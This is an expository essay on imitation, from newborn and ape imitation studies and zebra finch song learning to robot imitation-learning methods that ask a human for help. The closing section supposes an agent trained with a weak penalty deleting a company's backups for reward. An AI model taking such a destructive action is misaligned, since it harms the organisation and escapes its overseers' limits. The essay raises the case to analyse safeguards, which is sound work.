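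2. She represents the gesture as a relation between parts of the body, such as a tongue that extends beyond the lips.
3. She tries a movement and feels the position that results.
4. She compares this position with the one she saw, and corrects the movement if they differ.

In this theory, infants practise by "body babbling", moving about on their own and learning which movements lead to which positions, but their ability to compare a position they feel with one they see is innate.

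Meltzoff and Moore cite an error as evidence that infants aim at a target. When an adult put out his tongue at the corner of his mouth, 7 of 10 six-week-olds at some point put out their tongues while turning their heads to the side, compared with 9 of 30 infants who had seen other gestures. The adult had not turned his head, but turning the head is another way to point the tongue sideways. The theory leaves open how an infant recognises that the adult's tongue corresponds to her own. She might recognise it by its shape or by its characteristic movement, and Meltzoff and Moore accept that their data can't show which.

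According to Cecilia Heyes's theory of associative sequence learning, a child links the sight of a movement to the command for it because the two have often occurred together, much as a dog links a bell to food. The child doesn't have to compare her movement with the one she sees, or know that they are alike.

A child can see her hands as she moves them, but she needs help to connect her facial movements with how they look. *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System* (Catmur, Walsh and Heyes, 2007) mentions mirrors, adults who imitate infants, and people who react in the same way to the same event, such as spectators at a sports match. The match is a confounder because it causes both the child's reaction and the similar reactions she sees, but this helps her, since she only has to learn which of her movements goes with which sight.

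Occurring together often is not enough for learning of this kind. The sight also has to be more likely when the child makes the movement than when she doesn't. A common measure of this is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{see} \mid \text{do}) - P(\text{see} \mid \text{not do}).$$

Suppose that when a girl raises her eyebrows, her father raises his within a second 40% of the time, and that he raises his in only 5% of the other seconds. The difference, $\Delta P$, is 0.35, so she should learn to link her movement with his. If he blinks in a quarter of all seconds whatever she does, $\Delta P$ for blinking is zero, and she should learn nothing from the many times they blink together.

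Newborns have had almost no chance to see other people make the same movements they are making. If they can imitate facial movements, that would be strong evidence against Heyes's theory.

### Whether newborns imitate

Before 1977, most psychologists followed Jean Piaget in thinking that facial imitation begins at 8 to 12 months. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, tested infants 12 to 21 days old. In the first experiment, six infants watched an adult push out his lips, open his mouth, stick out his tongue or move his fingers in sequence. Coders saw only videos of the infants and guessed which gesture each infant was imitating. They chose a gesture most often when the adult had just shown it.

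In the second experiment, 12 infants sucked on a pacifier during the demonstration. The adult removed it only after he had stopped gesturing and his face was neutral again, so he couldn't adjust his timing to the infants' responses. The infants put out their tongues more after he put out his tongue than after he opened his mouth, and the reverse was true for opening their mouths. Comparing two gestures is important because the excitement of seeing a moving face may be enough to make an infant put out her tongue.

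Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) extended this comparison in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*. They recruited 106 infants and tested them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. At each age, the infants saw nine gestures and two moving objects for a minute each. An infant who imitates tongue protrusion should put out her tongue more when she sees that gesture than when she sees any of the other ten displays.

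The infants put out their tongues more often when they saw someone do the same than when they saw seven of the ten other displays, including the objects, the hand gestures and the sounds. But they did so just as often when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. If mouth opening had been the only comparison, the researchers would have reported imitation at 1 and 9 weeks. Across nine gestures at four ages, the matching response was more frequent than at least one alternative in 14 of 36 cases, but never more frequent than all of them.

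Beating all ten alternatives is a demanding test. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and the comparisons were independent, all ten would succeed only 11% of the time. The comparisons share data, so the true figure would be higher, but a weak, real effect could still fail. I find the pattern more convincing than the count, because the three alternatives that drew as much tongue protrusion as the tongue gesture were all silent moving faces, as we would expect if excitement were the cause. Excitement does not fully explain the results, though, since Oostenbroek and colleagues point out that adults making sounds did not have the same effect.

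In *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2017) replied that the experiment had 11 flaws that biased it towards finding no imitation. They reanalysed the same data and reported that infants imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) examined recordings of 42 newborns, all no more than three days old, frame by frame and reported that they imitated tongue, head and finger gestures.

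Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, infants produced a gesture more often after seeing it, by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96). However, the research group explained why some studies found imitation and others didn't, while none of 13 differences in method did. Six of 16 groups consistently found it. Most results clustered around zero, and the largest effects came from imprecise studies. No equally imprecise studies had negative results. This gap is what one would expect if researchers had left their failures unpublished.

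Davis and colleagues, who all worked on the 2016 study, see two possible explanations. The successful groups may share a feature of their method that nobody has recorded, or newborns may not imitate and the positive average may come from researchers' freedom in how they collect and analyse data. The second seems more likely, because proponents have had forty years to identify such a feature. Some of their advice also conflicts, for example on whether infants should see the experimenter's face before the test.

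If newborns don't imitate, the claim that matching is innate loses its main evidence, but this doesn't prove that children learn to match by association, because an inherited ability can mature months or years after birth. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may first appear at about 6 to 8 months, by which time infants have also had plenty of opportunity to learn.

### Reversing mirror responses

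Some researchers looked to mirror neurons for an inborn solution to the correspondence problem. These brain cells, first discovered in monkeys, fire both when a monkey picks up a grape with its fingertips and when it sees a person do so. OECS reports that disrupting a human brain area with mirror properties interferes with imitation, so such cells are probably involved. But they don't solve the problem, because researchers still have to explain how a cell came to respond to both seeing and performing the same movement.

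Catmur and colleagues tested whether experience could change the match between observed and performed movements. A magnetic pulse over the brain's motor area makes the hand muscles twitch. The muscle that moves the index finger normally twitches more while a person watches an index finger move, and the little finger's muscle twitches more while they watch a little finger move. After measuring this, Catmur and colleagues trained eight people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move. Eight others practised moving the same finger that they saw. Each person completed 864 trials.

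A day later, the responses of the people with mismatched training had reversed, so that watching an index finger move now affected the little finger's muscle more than watching a little finger move did. The other group's responses hadn't changed. Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often, so the difference must come from how the seen and performed movements were paired.

The researchers had picked these 16 people from 44 because they showed the clearest mirror effect. People chosen for an extreme result usually give a less extreme one when tested again. That could have weakened the effect in both groups, but it would not explain a reversal in only one. A bigger limitation is that the participants were adults. The experiment shows that pairing can change mirror responses, but it could presumably change an inborn link too.

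Evidence from infants is more relevant to how the links first arise. *The role of sensorimotor experience in the development of mimicry in infancy* reports a study in which 4-month-olds watched videos of faces and hands while sensors recorded muscle activity too slight to see. The researchers asked whether infants whose mothers imitated their facial expressions more often had a stronger tendency to mimic those expressions. They did not expect the same for hand movements, because infants can watch their own hands. OECS cites the study in support of learned associations. But a lively infant may give her mother more to imitate, so a correlation would not show which caused the other. A better test would be to ask randomly chosen parents to imitate one expression for several weeks.

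### How a zebra finch learns its song

Copying a sound avoids the hardest part of the correspondence problem, since an animal can hear both its own voice and its tutor's. *Correctness is its own reward* describes how a juvenile male zebra finch memorises the courtship song of an adult male. He then practises by himself, starting with babbling, and gradually brings his own song closer to the one he remembers.

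Nobody rewards him for a good copy, so he has to generate the reward himself. Let $x$ be a list of numbers that describe the sound he has just made, such as its pitch, and $m$ the corresponding list for the memorised sound. A simple version of the reward and of the learning signal is

$$r = -\|x - m\|^2, \qquad \delta = r - \bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the reward he has come to expect. Suppose he sings a note 30 hertz too high. If he usually misses by 50 hertz, $\delta$ is $-900 + 2500 = 1600$, and he should make the same adjustment again. Some weeks later, when he usually misses by only 10 hertz, the same note gives $\delta = -900 + 100 = -800$, and he should avoid it.

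In many animals, dopamine signals whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, which is the role of $\delta$ here. According to *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior*, cells in the dopamine-producing part of the finch's midbrain respond to errors the bird perceives in its own singing. Dopamine also seems to be necessary for song learning. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that juveniles copied their tutor's song poorly after researchers depleted the dopamine in Area X, a brain region involved in song learning. Depletion might simply make a bird less keen to practise, so the depletion result and the midbrain recordings are more persuasive together than either is alone.

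In laboratory animals that work for food, the dopamine signal often occurs at the reward at first, then shifts with training to an earlier event that predicts the reward. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* describes a search for a similar shift in recent recordings from young finches. At about 70 days old, the birds had no dopamine signal at the start of the motif, the sequence of syllables that makes up the song. They had one at about 89 days, when the song was almost fixed. Other studies found that dopamine follows the quality of individual syllables while the bird is learning. If the process is the same in finches as in animals trained with food, a finch's own judgement of his song affects his brain much as food affects theirs.

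The tutor's presence matters as well as his song, however. In *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation*, juvenile finches that lived with a tutor throughout development, or met the same tutor again, scored 65.2 for similarity to his song, compared with 48.4 for juveniles that heard recordings. Among 23 birds with a tutor, those that approached him more often to listen copied him better, and this accounted for 56% of the variation in how well they copied. Good learners may just be more interested, but a drug that increases the effect of dopamine also made average birds approach more. A young finch partly chooses what it learns from, unlike a network trained on a fixed set of recordings.

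### Copying the movement or the result

Psychologists use "imitation" narrowly, for cases where watching someone causes the observer's body to move in a similar way. Emulation means reproducing the result without copying the movement. In an example from OECS, someone who sees a potato move across a plate can push her own potato along the same path without holding her fork the same way.

If a girl sees her father lift a block with his whole hand and then does the same, she may be imitating him, or she may just be lifting it in the obvious way. A two-action test can help distinguish these possibilities. The girl sees her father use his whole hand on some trials and only his fingertips on others, and if her grip tends to follow his, she is imitating. Researchers sometimes also show the block rising by itself, to find out how much an observer learns from the result alone.

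In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten published an experiment in which young chimpanzees and children aged three to four watched a person push a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then into a hole in the front to get a reward out. The first step was useless because a stick in the top hole couldn't reach the reward, but this was visible only when the box was transparent. The chimpanzees copied both steps with an opaque box and mostly left out the useless one with a transparent box. The children copied both steps with either box. Psychologists call this copying of unnecessary steps overimitation.

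Copying a step that might be useless can be sensible. Suppose the step takes 2 seconds, there is a 10% chance that the box won't open without it, and skipping it when it is needed would waste a minute. Copying takes 2 seconds and saves 6 on average. This would explain what both species did with the opaque box. With the transparent box, the chance that the step matters is close to zero, so copying it wastes time unless the child misunderstands the mechanism or has another reason to copy.

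Davis and colleagues cite Horner and Whiten's study as evidence that great apes typically reproduce results and rarely copy particular sequences of actions, especially useless ones. Other evidence suggests that whether apes imitate depends heavily on how they were raised. OECS describes convincing experiments, with two-action tests and similar controls, in which chimpanzees raised by people from birth imitated. In one study, such chimpanzees imitated actions on objects as well as children aged 18 to 30 months did, and better than chimpanzees raised by their mothers. Chimpanzees have also learned to copy people's movements when trainers rewarded closer and closer approximations. The evidence for imitation in apes raised by their mothers remains controversial.

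This pattern fits the view that animals learn to imitate through social interaction. But chimpanzees raised by people are also more familiar with human objects and experimenters, and this familiarity could itself help them in such tests. Comparisons with children are also less fair when the demonstrator is a person, as in Horner and Whiten's experiment, because the child watches a body like her own while the ape has to match movements across species. Experiments with ape demonstrators would be fairer, though it's harder to get an ape to repeat a useless step on request.

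Claudio Tennie and others argue that nonhuman apes can't copy the form of an action even where it would help them, and that this limits how much their tool use can improve from one generation to the next. The argument assumes that technology depends on copying movements, which is doubtful. OECS describes an experiment in which successive groups of people built towers from raw spaghetti. The towers improved just as much when each group saw only the previous group's finished tower as when it watched that group build. The next builder can learn most of what they need from a finished tower, but a bow or a wink leaves no object to inspect. Imitation may therefore matter more for gestures and rituals than for tools.

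### The lamp and the forehead

If children sometimes copy movements and sometimes only results, they may have a reason for copying one or the other. The best-known evidence comes from a task in which an adult leans forward and switches on a lamp with her forehead. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports that almost 70% of the 14-month-olds who saw Meltzoff do this in the 1980s later copied it from memory, while none of the infants who hadn't seen it did the same.

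György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király changed the task in 2002. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes how one group of infants saw an adult whose hands rested free on the table, while another saw an adult who had wrapped herself in a cloth, hands included, as if she were cold. Infants mostly used their heads after watching the adult with free hands, and their hands after watching the wrapped one. Gergely and his colleagues concluded that infants reason about what they see, inferring that an adult with free hands must have a reason to use her head, while a wrapped adult has no choice.

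*Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* repeated both conditions and added two more to test whether the wrapping had distracted the infants from the head movement.

| Adult's hands | Change to the original task | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|---|
| Free | None | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Wrapped | None | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Wrapped | Infants first got used to the sight | 11 of 15 (73%) |
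| Free | Added distraction | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The first two rows confirm the original difference. The third is hard to reconcile with the rational explanation, because the adult still couldn't use her hands, yet infants who had got used to her copied the head movement as often as those in any other condition. The fourth row is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference that large from the first row nearly a third of the time. Every infant in all four conditions also touched the lamp by hand, so even those who used their heads didn't treat the head movement as the only way.

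Paulus and colleagues instead claim that infants imitate when the adult's posture resembles their own and the action has a visible effect. An infant who leans forward probably puts her hands on the table for balance, as the adult with free hands did, so that adult is easier to copy. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) summarise this account in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* and object that the results have other explanations. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also reports no evidence of rational inference. Infants may still reason about other people's options, but the lamp experiments are no longer good evidence that they do.

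### How far the formal models fit

Melo, Lopes and colleagues, in *A unified framework for imitation-like behaviors*, translate the psychologists' categories into reinforcement learning. They first ask whether the imitator already has a reward function. If it does, it could learn the task by itself, and a demonstration only speeds up the learning. In their test, a learner clearing objects off a table reached an empty table on about 42% of its steps after a good demonstration and on 35% without one. A chimpanzee at a puzzle box is in a similar position, because it wants the food whether or not anyone shows it how to get the food out.

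If the imitator has no reward function, it has to build one from the demonstration. The simplest way is to treat the last state, $s_N$, as the goal:

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} +10 & \text{if } s = s_N,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Melo and colleagues call this emulation. They reserve "real" imitation for inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the whole demonstration to infer a reward. This is confusing because psychologists would often use the terms the opposite way. A learner that infers "she wants the lamp on" will use its hands to turn it on, and OECS would not count that as imitation.

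**Babbling and inverse models.** An infant who waves her arms and learns what each movement does resembles a robot that sends random commands to train an inverse dynamics model. The comparison works well for her hands, which she can see, but not for her face. Babbling only tells her how each facial movement feels, and an inverse model trained on those feelings can't label a demonstration that she sees. Meltzoff and Moore explain the link between the two with an inborn comparison. Heyes relies on parents who copy their infants. This copying makes the parent's face respond to the infant's commands almost as her own does, so she in effect learns an inverse model of the parent's face.

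A finch's song "babbling" is closer to training by GAIL than to learning an inverse model. A robot learning an inverse model can collect its random data before it has seen any demonstration, but the finch hears the song first and adjusts his practice towards it. An imitator trained by GAIL is similarly rewarded for resembling the demonstrator. However, GAIL's discriminator keeps changing as the imitator improves, whereas the finch presumably compares his song with a fairly stable memory.

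**Emulation and matching outcomes.** The formal measure that compares only final states describes the chimpanzees with the transparent box quite well, but not the same animals with the opaque box, where they also copied the useless step. A fixed measure can't account for both results, because what a chimpanzee reproduces seems to depend on how much of the mechanism it can see, which the formal definition doesn't include.

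The formal definition reveals an ambiguity in the experiment. If the measure compares intermediate states as well as the final one, "stick in the top hole" is itself a result, and a chimpanzee could reproduce it while holding the stick in its own way. Copying the useless step therefore doesn't show that the chimpanzees or the children copied anyone's movements.

**Reading goals and inferring rewards.** The rational explanation of the lamp experiment is easy to write as reward inference. Suppose an infant thinks there is a 20% chance that the adult wants to use her head in particular, and an 80% chance that she only wants the light on. An adult who only wants the light on uses her head 5% of the time if her hands are free, and always if they are wrapped. After seeing the head movement, the infant should believe that the head matters with probability

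$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.83 \quad \text{(hands free)}, \qquad \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 1} = 0.2 \quad \text{(wrapped)}.$$

With suitably chosen numbers, reward inference comes fairly close to the 71% and 29% in the replication, but so does distraction. If the wrapping makes 60% of infants miss the head movement and the rest copy it at the usual rate, about 29% will copy it. Only the third row of the table distinguishes the two accounts. Getting used to the wrapping doesn't free the adult's hands, so reward inference still gives 0.2, while the distraction account predicts a return to about 71%. The result was 73%. The formula assumes that the infant noticed everything relevant, which is reasonable for a computer reading a complete record but much less so for a 14-month-old.

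Overimitation is a more basic problem for the comparison. Inverse reinforcement learning normally has the imitator adopt the reward it infers. A child at the transparent box may understand perfectly well that the top hole does nothing, and still want to do things the way the adult does. Her own reward is then something like

$$r_{\text{child}} = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda \times (\text{similarity to the adult}),$$

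and she copies the useless step if the second term is worth more to her than the 2 seconds it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann included a reward for doing whatever the demonstrator does among their absurd explanations of behaviour. For this child, it may be part of the truth. If we scored her only by how quickly she gets the prize out of the box, she would do worse than a chimpanzee, although she may have learned how people around her do things, which the chimpanzee hasn't. OECS considers it unsettled whether children inherit this motive or acquire it because adults approve when they copy.

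## Making imitated actions safe to carry out

A child who copies an adult usually has that adult nearby to step in. A robot may have nobody watching, so its designers have to decide beforehand which copied actions it may carry out alone and when it must ask for help.

The imitation gap is a poor guide to safety because it is an average. In the drive that earns a point for each second in lane, the demonstrator averages 590 points. One imitator matches him except that it drifts over the line for one second on every trip, so its gap is 1 point. Another matches him exactly on 999 trips out of 1,000 but crashes at the start of the other one, so its gap is only 0.59 points and it appears to be the better driver.

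An average over the situations the demonstrator faced also leaves out those he never faced. Even copying him perfectly can be dangerous if the imitator lacks his skill, for example when he takes the wet bend at 80 kilometres an hour.

### Acting only where the plausible models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for tasks that can't be restarted. Earlier theory assumes repeated attempts from a fresh start, which a driver with only one car can't make after a crash. In their other example, a sales representative who emails clients can't reset one who has taken offence, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients need.

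The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies for the demonstrator, which we can call models, and a prior weight for each. A model gives the probability of every action after any history. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
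2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.
4. If the demonstrator chose, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If it chose for itself, it leaves them alone.

In symbols, with $h$ for the history, $\Pi_\alpha$ for the kept models and $q$ for the probability of asking,

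$$\pi_I(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad q(h) = 1 - \sum_a \pi_I(a \mid h).$$

Suppose two models of the demonstrator remain when the imitator reaches a junction. One gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2. If the first model is true, the demonstrator's answers bring the totals to $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.64$ for left and $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.36$ for right.

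An imitator that averaged the two models would go left with probability 0.6 and never ask. The difference matters more for dangerous actions. If one model assigns a 1% probability to driving onto the verge and the other assigns zero, the averaging imitator drives onto the verge once in 200 decisions, while the cautious one does so only if the demonstrator tells it to.

Each answer also helps settle which model is right. If the first model is true and both start with equal weights, about 56 answers will typically reduce the second model's weight to 1%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the imitator would then drop that model and stop asking, after roughly 280 steps. The imitator's own choices never count as evidence about the demonstrator, so step 4 also prevents self-delusion about his policy.

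### The bounds and what they cost

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the place needs a Michelin star. She answers each question at random, with a probability of "yes" that is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on the client and the question, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible models. A client quits when the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities.

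In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the employee about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients make requests in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked in about 4% of the steps that required a decision. After 1,000 steps of one run, the plausible models' probabilities for one recommendation ranged from 11% to 44%, while the true probability was 22%. The imitator therefore made that recommendation by itself half as often as the employee would have, and left more of the decisions to her.

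The theorems require the true policy to be on the list. If its prior weight is $w$, it stays among the kept models forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. As long as it stays, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator is. Including the actions the demonstrator chooses when asked, the total probability of an action is at most $1 + q$ times the demonstrator's. At the junction, the total for right was 0.36, which is exactly 1.2 times 0.3.

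The imitator also asks less and less often, because

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} q_t^{3}\Big] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. It may never stop asking altogether, but the probability of asking tends to zero.

These facts limit how much more likely the imitator can make an accident. If it asks with probability 0.2 at each of ten steps, any event becomes at most $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ times as probable, so a one-in-a-million accident stays below seven in a million. On longer runs, nobody knows in advance how much the imitator will ask. For that case, Cohen and colleagues prove that an event $B$ in the first $t$ steps satisfies

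$$P_I(B) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\Big(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27\,P_D(B)} - 3\log\log\Big(1 + \frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_D(B)^{1/3}}\Big)\Big)^{3}},$$

where $P_D(B)$ is the event's probability if the demonstrator acts throughout. $P_I(B)$ is its probability with the imitator, counting only runs in which the true policy stays among the kept models.

The bound goes to zero as $P_D(B)$ does, but extremely slowly. With the two models at the junction, equal prior weights, $\alpha = 0.01$ and 100 steps, it guarantees a chance of at most 1% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about $10^{-21{,}000}$. The bound on how often the imitator asks is just as loose. If all the travel agency's models start with equal weights, it is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ for a run in which the imitator asked about 487 times. The bounds are therefore too loose to use for certifying a particular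 machine. The theorem is still useful because it holds without restarts or a limit on how bad an event can be, and because events the demonstrator would never cause don't happen as long as the true policy stays on the list.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computer model of a real demonstrator will always be somewhat wrong, and that they have no general advice on choosing $\alpha$, which should be well below $w$. The computation required is another obstacle. If the list of candidate models contains every program that runs in linear time, with each extra bit of length halving the prior weight, the imitator is computable in principle. But if the demonstrator's policy takes a program of 1,000 bits, the imitator has to consider around $2^{1000}$ programs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

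The bound on accidents also assumes that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. This assumption fails when the driver has a mirror and the imitator doesn't, because the driver's lane changes are then safer than the imitator's. It also fails when a robot has weaker brakes than the demonstrator's car. The bound therefore doesn't cover an imitator that lacks such knowledge or ability.

### Rules for asking in practice

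Practical systems rely on signs of trouble that take less computation to detect than disagreement among thousands of models, and they also have to limit demands on the demonstrator's time. DAgger counters compounding error by having the demonstrator label every situation the imitator reaches. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that people label badly when they aren't driving, because they can't feel the results of their answers, and that they tire quickly.

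SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict from the camera image whether the imitator's steering will differ from the demonstrator's by more than a fixed threshold. When the network predicts such a difference, the demonstrator takes over, and SafeDAgger adds only these moments to the training data. In a racing simulator, with a program as the demonstrator, SafeDAgger queried the demonstrator far less often than DAgger did, and its imitator completed more laps without crashing. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2020) limits the queries further, to the types of trajectory on which the imitator performs worst.

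A difference in actions is a crude measure of danger. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that a gripper can safely stray from the demonstrator's path in open air but not while it is closing on an object. Their robot asks for help for either of two reasons:

- **Novelty.** The robot trains several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and measures how much their actions vary. A large variation suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.
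- **Risk.** A network estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from here, with later success counting for slightly less. The risk is 1 minus this estimate.

The novelty rule resembles the test that Cohen and colleagues use but lacks its guarantee, because a few networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. The risk rule covers situations that are familiar but difficult, such as placing something on a crowded shelf.

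The user sets a budget for how often the robot asks for help, for example 1% of steps. The robot then asks whenever the novelty or the risk is higher than in 99% of the situations it has visited. Because either is enough, it could ask in up to 2% of similar situations. The budget makes the workload predictable but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A robot with an estimated 30% chance of failing will carry on by itself if the worst 1% of its situations are riskier than that.

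Interruptions have a cost of their own. If $C$ is the number of interventions, $L$ the time lost in switching and $I$ the average time in control, Hoque and colleagues measure the burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I).$$

If each intervention loses an additional 20 seconds, ten 5-second interventions take 250 seconds in total, while two 25-second interventions take 90. The person therefore keeps control until the risk has fallen below its median and the robot's action would nearly match hers.

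When the trained robot could still call for help, it succeeded every time at inserting a peg in simulation and at routing a real cable. Ten people also supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people performed 58% better.

In other systems, the person watches and takes over whenever she thinks it necessary. Hoque and colleagues consider this impractical when a few people supervise many robots, but the company Physical Intelligence used it in November 2025 to collect corrections for its robot model $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$. In each round of training the model to assemble cardboard boxes, the company collected 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025).

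| Method | Who decides when the demonstrator helps | How often he helps |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Nobody, since he labels everything | 100% of recorded steps |
| ThriftyDAgger | The robot | A budget set by the user, such as 1% of steps |
| Cohen and colleagues, travel agency | The imitator | 1.5% of steps, or 4% of requests |
| $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, box assembly | The person watching | 37.5% of attempts |

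The last figure isn't comparable with the others, because a box can take ten minutes to assemble and a single short correction is enough to count. The person also has to watch the attempts in which she makes no correction.

### Inferring constraints from what the demonstrator avoids

If nobody is available to answer, the imitator could work out from the demonstrations what is off limits and plan freely within those limits. This method, called constraint inference, looks for places or actions that the demonstrator avoided even though they would have served his goal.

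Take the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and suppose we already know the reward. A constraint rules out some of the paths. If these had a total probability of $p$, each of the others becomes $1/(1-p)$ times as probable as before. The probability of $n$ demonstrations that all respect the constraint therefore rises by a factor of

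$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-p}\Big)^{n}.$$

Suppose a robot watches someone cross a kitchen ten times, and its model predicts that 40% of walks will cross a patch of floor near the stove because it is on the shortest route. If none of the ten walks crosses the patch, assuming it is forbidden makes them about 165 times as probable as assuming it is allowed. For a corner that the model predicts only 1% of walks will cross, the factor is 1.1, so avoiding it in all ten walks is hardly evidence that it is forbidden.

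A robot can learn from a demonstration about dangers that the person had to avoid along the way, but not about dangers the person had no reason to approach. Demonstrations with different goals help because they take people past different places. The robot can then apply what it has learned about these dangers to tasks that nobody demonstrated.

Forbidding any path the demonstrator didn't use makes the demonstration more probable, so the constraint that fits best is a ban on everything the demonstrator didn't do. A usable method has to stop adding constraints before that point, for instance by accepting one only if it raises the probability by a large enough factor. Too many constraints make the robot slow or useless, but it may cross a wet floor if the method leaves out one it needs.

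As with other inferred rewards, behaviour alone may not show whether the person has a strict rule or a strong dislike. His behaviour also reflects his abilities. If he regularly drives round a wet bend at 80 kilometres an hour, constraint inference will not rule out that speed.

### Practice after demonstrations

A robot can discover its own limits by practising. Amin and colleagues trained $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ with a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, corrections and practice:

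1. The model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, already using the predictions and labels described in steps 3 and 4. It then trains on demonstrations of the particular task.
2. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts they take over to correct mistakes.
3. A second network learns to predict how many more steps the robot will need, with a large penalty for failure.
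4. The predictions show which recorded actions went better than expected. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a label that says "positive" or "negative".
5. When the robot works on its own, it always receives the label "positive".

The label depends on the advantage of an action. If each step costs 1 point and $V$ is the predicted total from a given moment, the advantage over the next $N$ steps is

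$$A = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and is expected to need another 100 steps, so $V(o_t) = -100$. If it is expected to need only 40 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is $-50 - 40 + 100 = 10$. If it crumples the shirt during those 50 steps and is then expected to need 120 more, the advantage is $-70$. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold chosen for each task count as positive, and so does every human correction.

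Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised the robot's successes per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, raised its success rate to 97%.

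Amin and colleagues found that corrections, in which a person takes over from the robot, helped with large mistakes but were not enough by themselves. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts do it inconsistently, and it can't improve fine points such as speed. People also still had to label the robot's attempts and reset the scene. In the theory behind DAgger, by contrast, the imitator needs no supervision beyond the demonstrator's answers.

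Practice addresses the problem of skill directly, because the robot learns from what happens when it acts with its own body. But the robot can usually learn about a mistake only by making it, which is acceptable when the mistake is spilling coffee but not when it is skidding on a wet bend.

### What a reward does to the guarantee

The cautious imitator is safe because it never takes an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Learning from reward deliberately removes this limit. Suppose that people making coffee reach across a hot steam pipe in 1% of their movements, that this always saves time and is always labeled "positive", and that 40% of all recorded movements have that label. By Bayes' rule, a robot that is always given this label will reach across the pipe in $0.01/0.4 = 2.5\%$ of its movements. *ExToken* (2026) notes that developers can keep refining such a policy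 with newly collected experience. Each round could raise the figure again. The reward penalizes reaching across the pipe only if doing so slows an attempt or leads someone to label the attempt a failure.

A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for departing from a trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models learn from reward with a penalty of this kind, which keeps them close to a base model that only predicts text. They argue that the penalty becomes unreliable when the base model is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do.

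The usual penalty for taking an action with certainty is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the base model gives the action. If the base model were the exact policy of a careful administrator who would never delete the company's backups, $p$ would be zero and the penalty infinite. But a model that has only learned to predict her can't rule out the deletion, and may give it a probability of one in a thousand. The penalty is then 6.9, and an agent will delete the backups if it expects more reward than that for doing so. Predictions are least certain in unfamiliar situations, so the penalty may be weakest in the situations where the agent most needs restraint.

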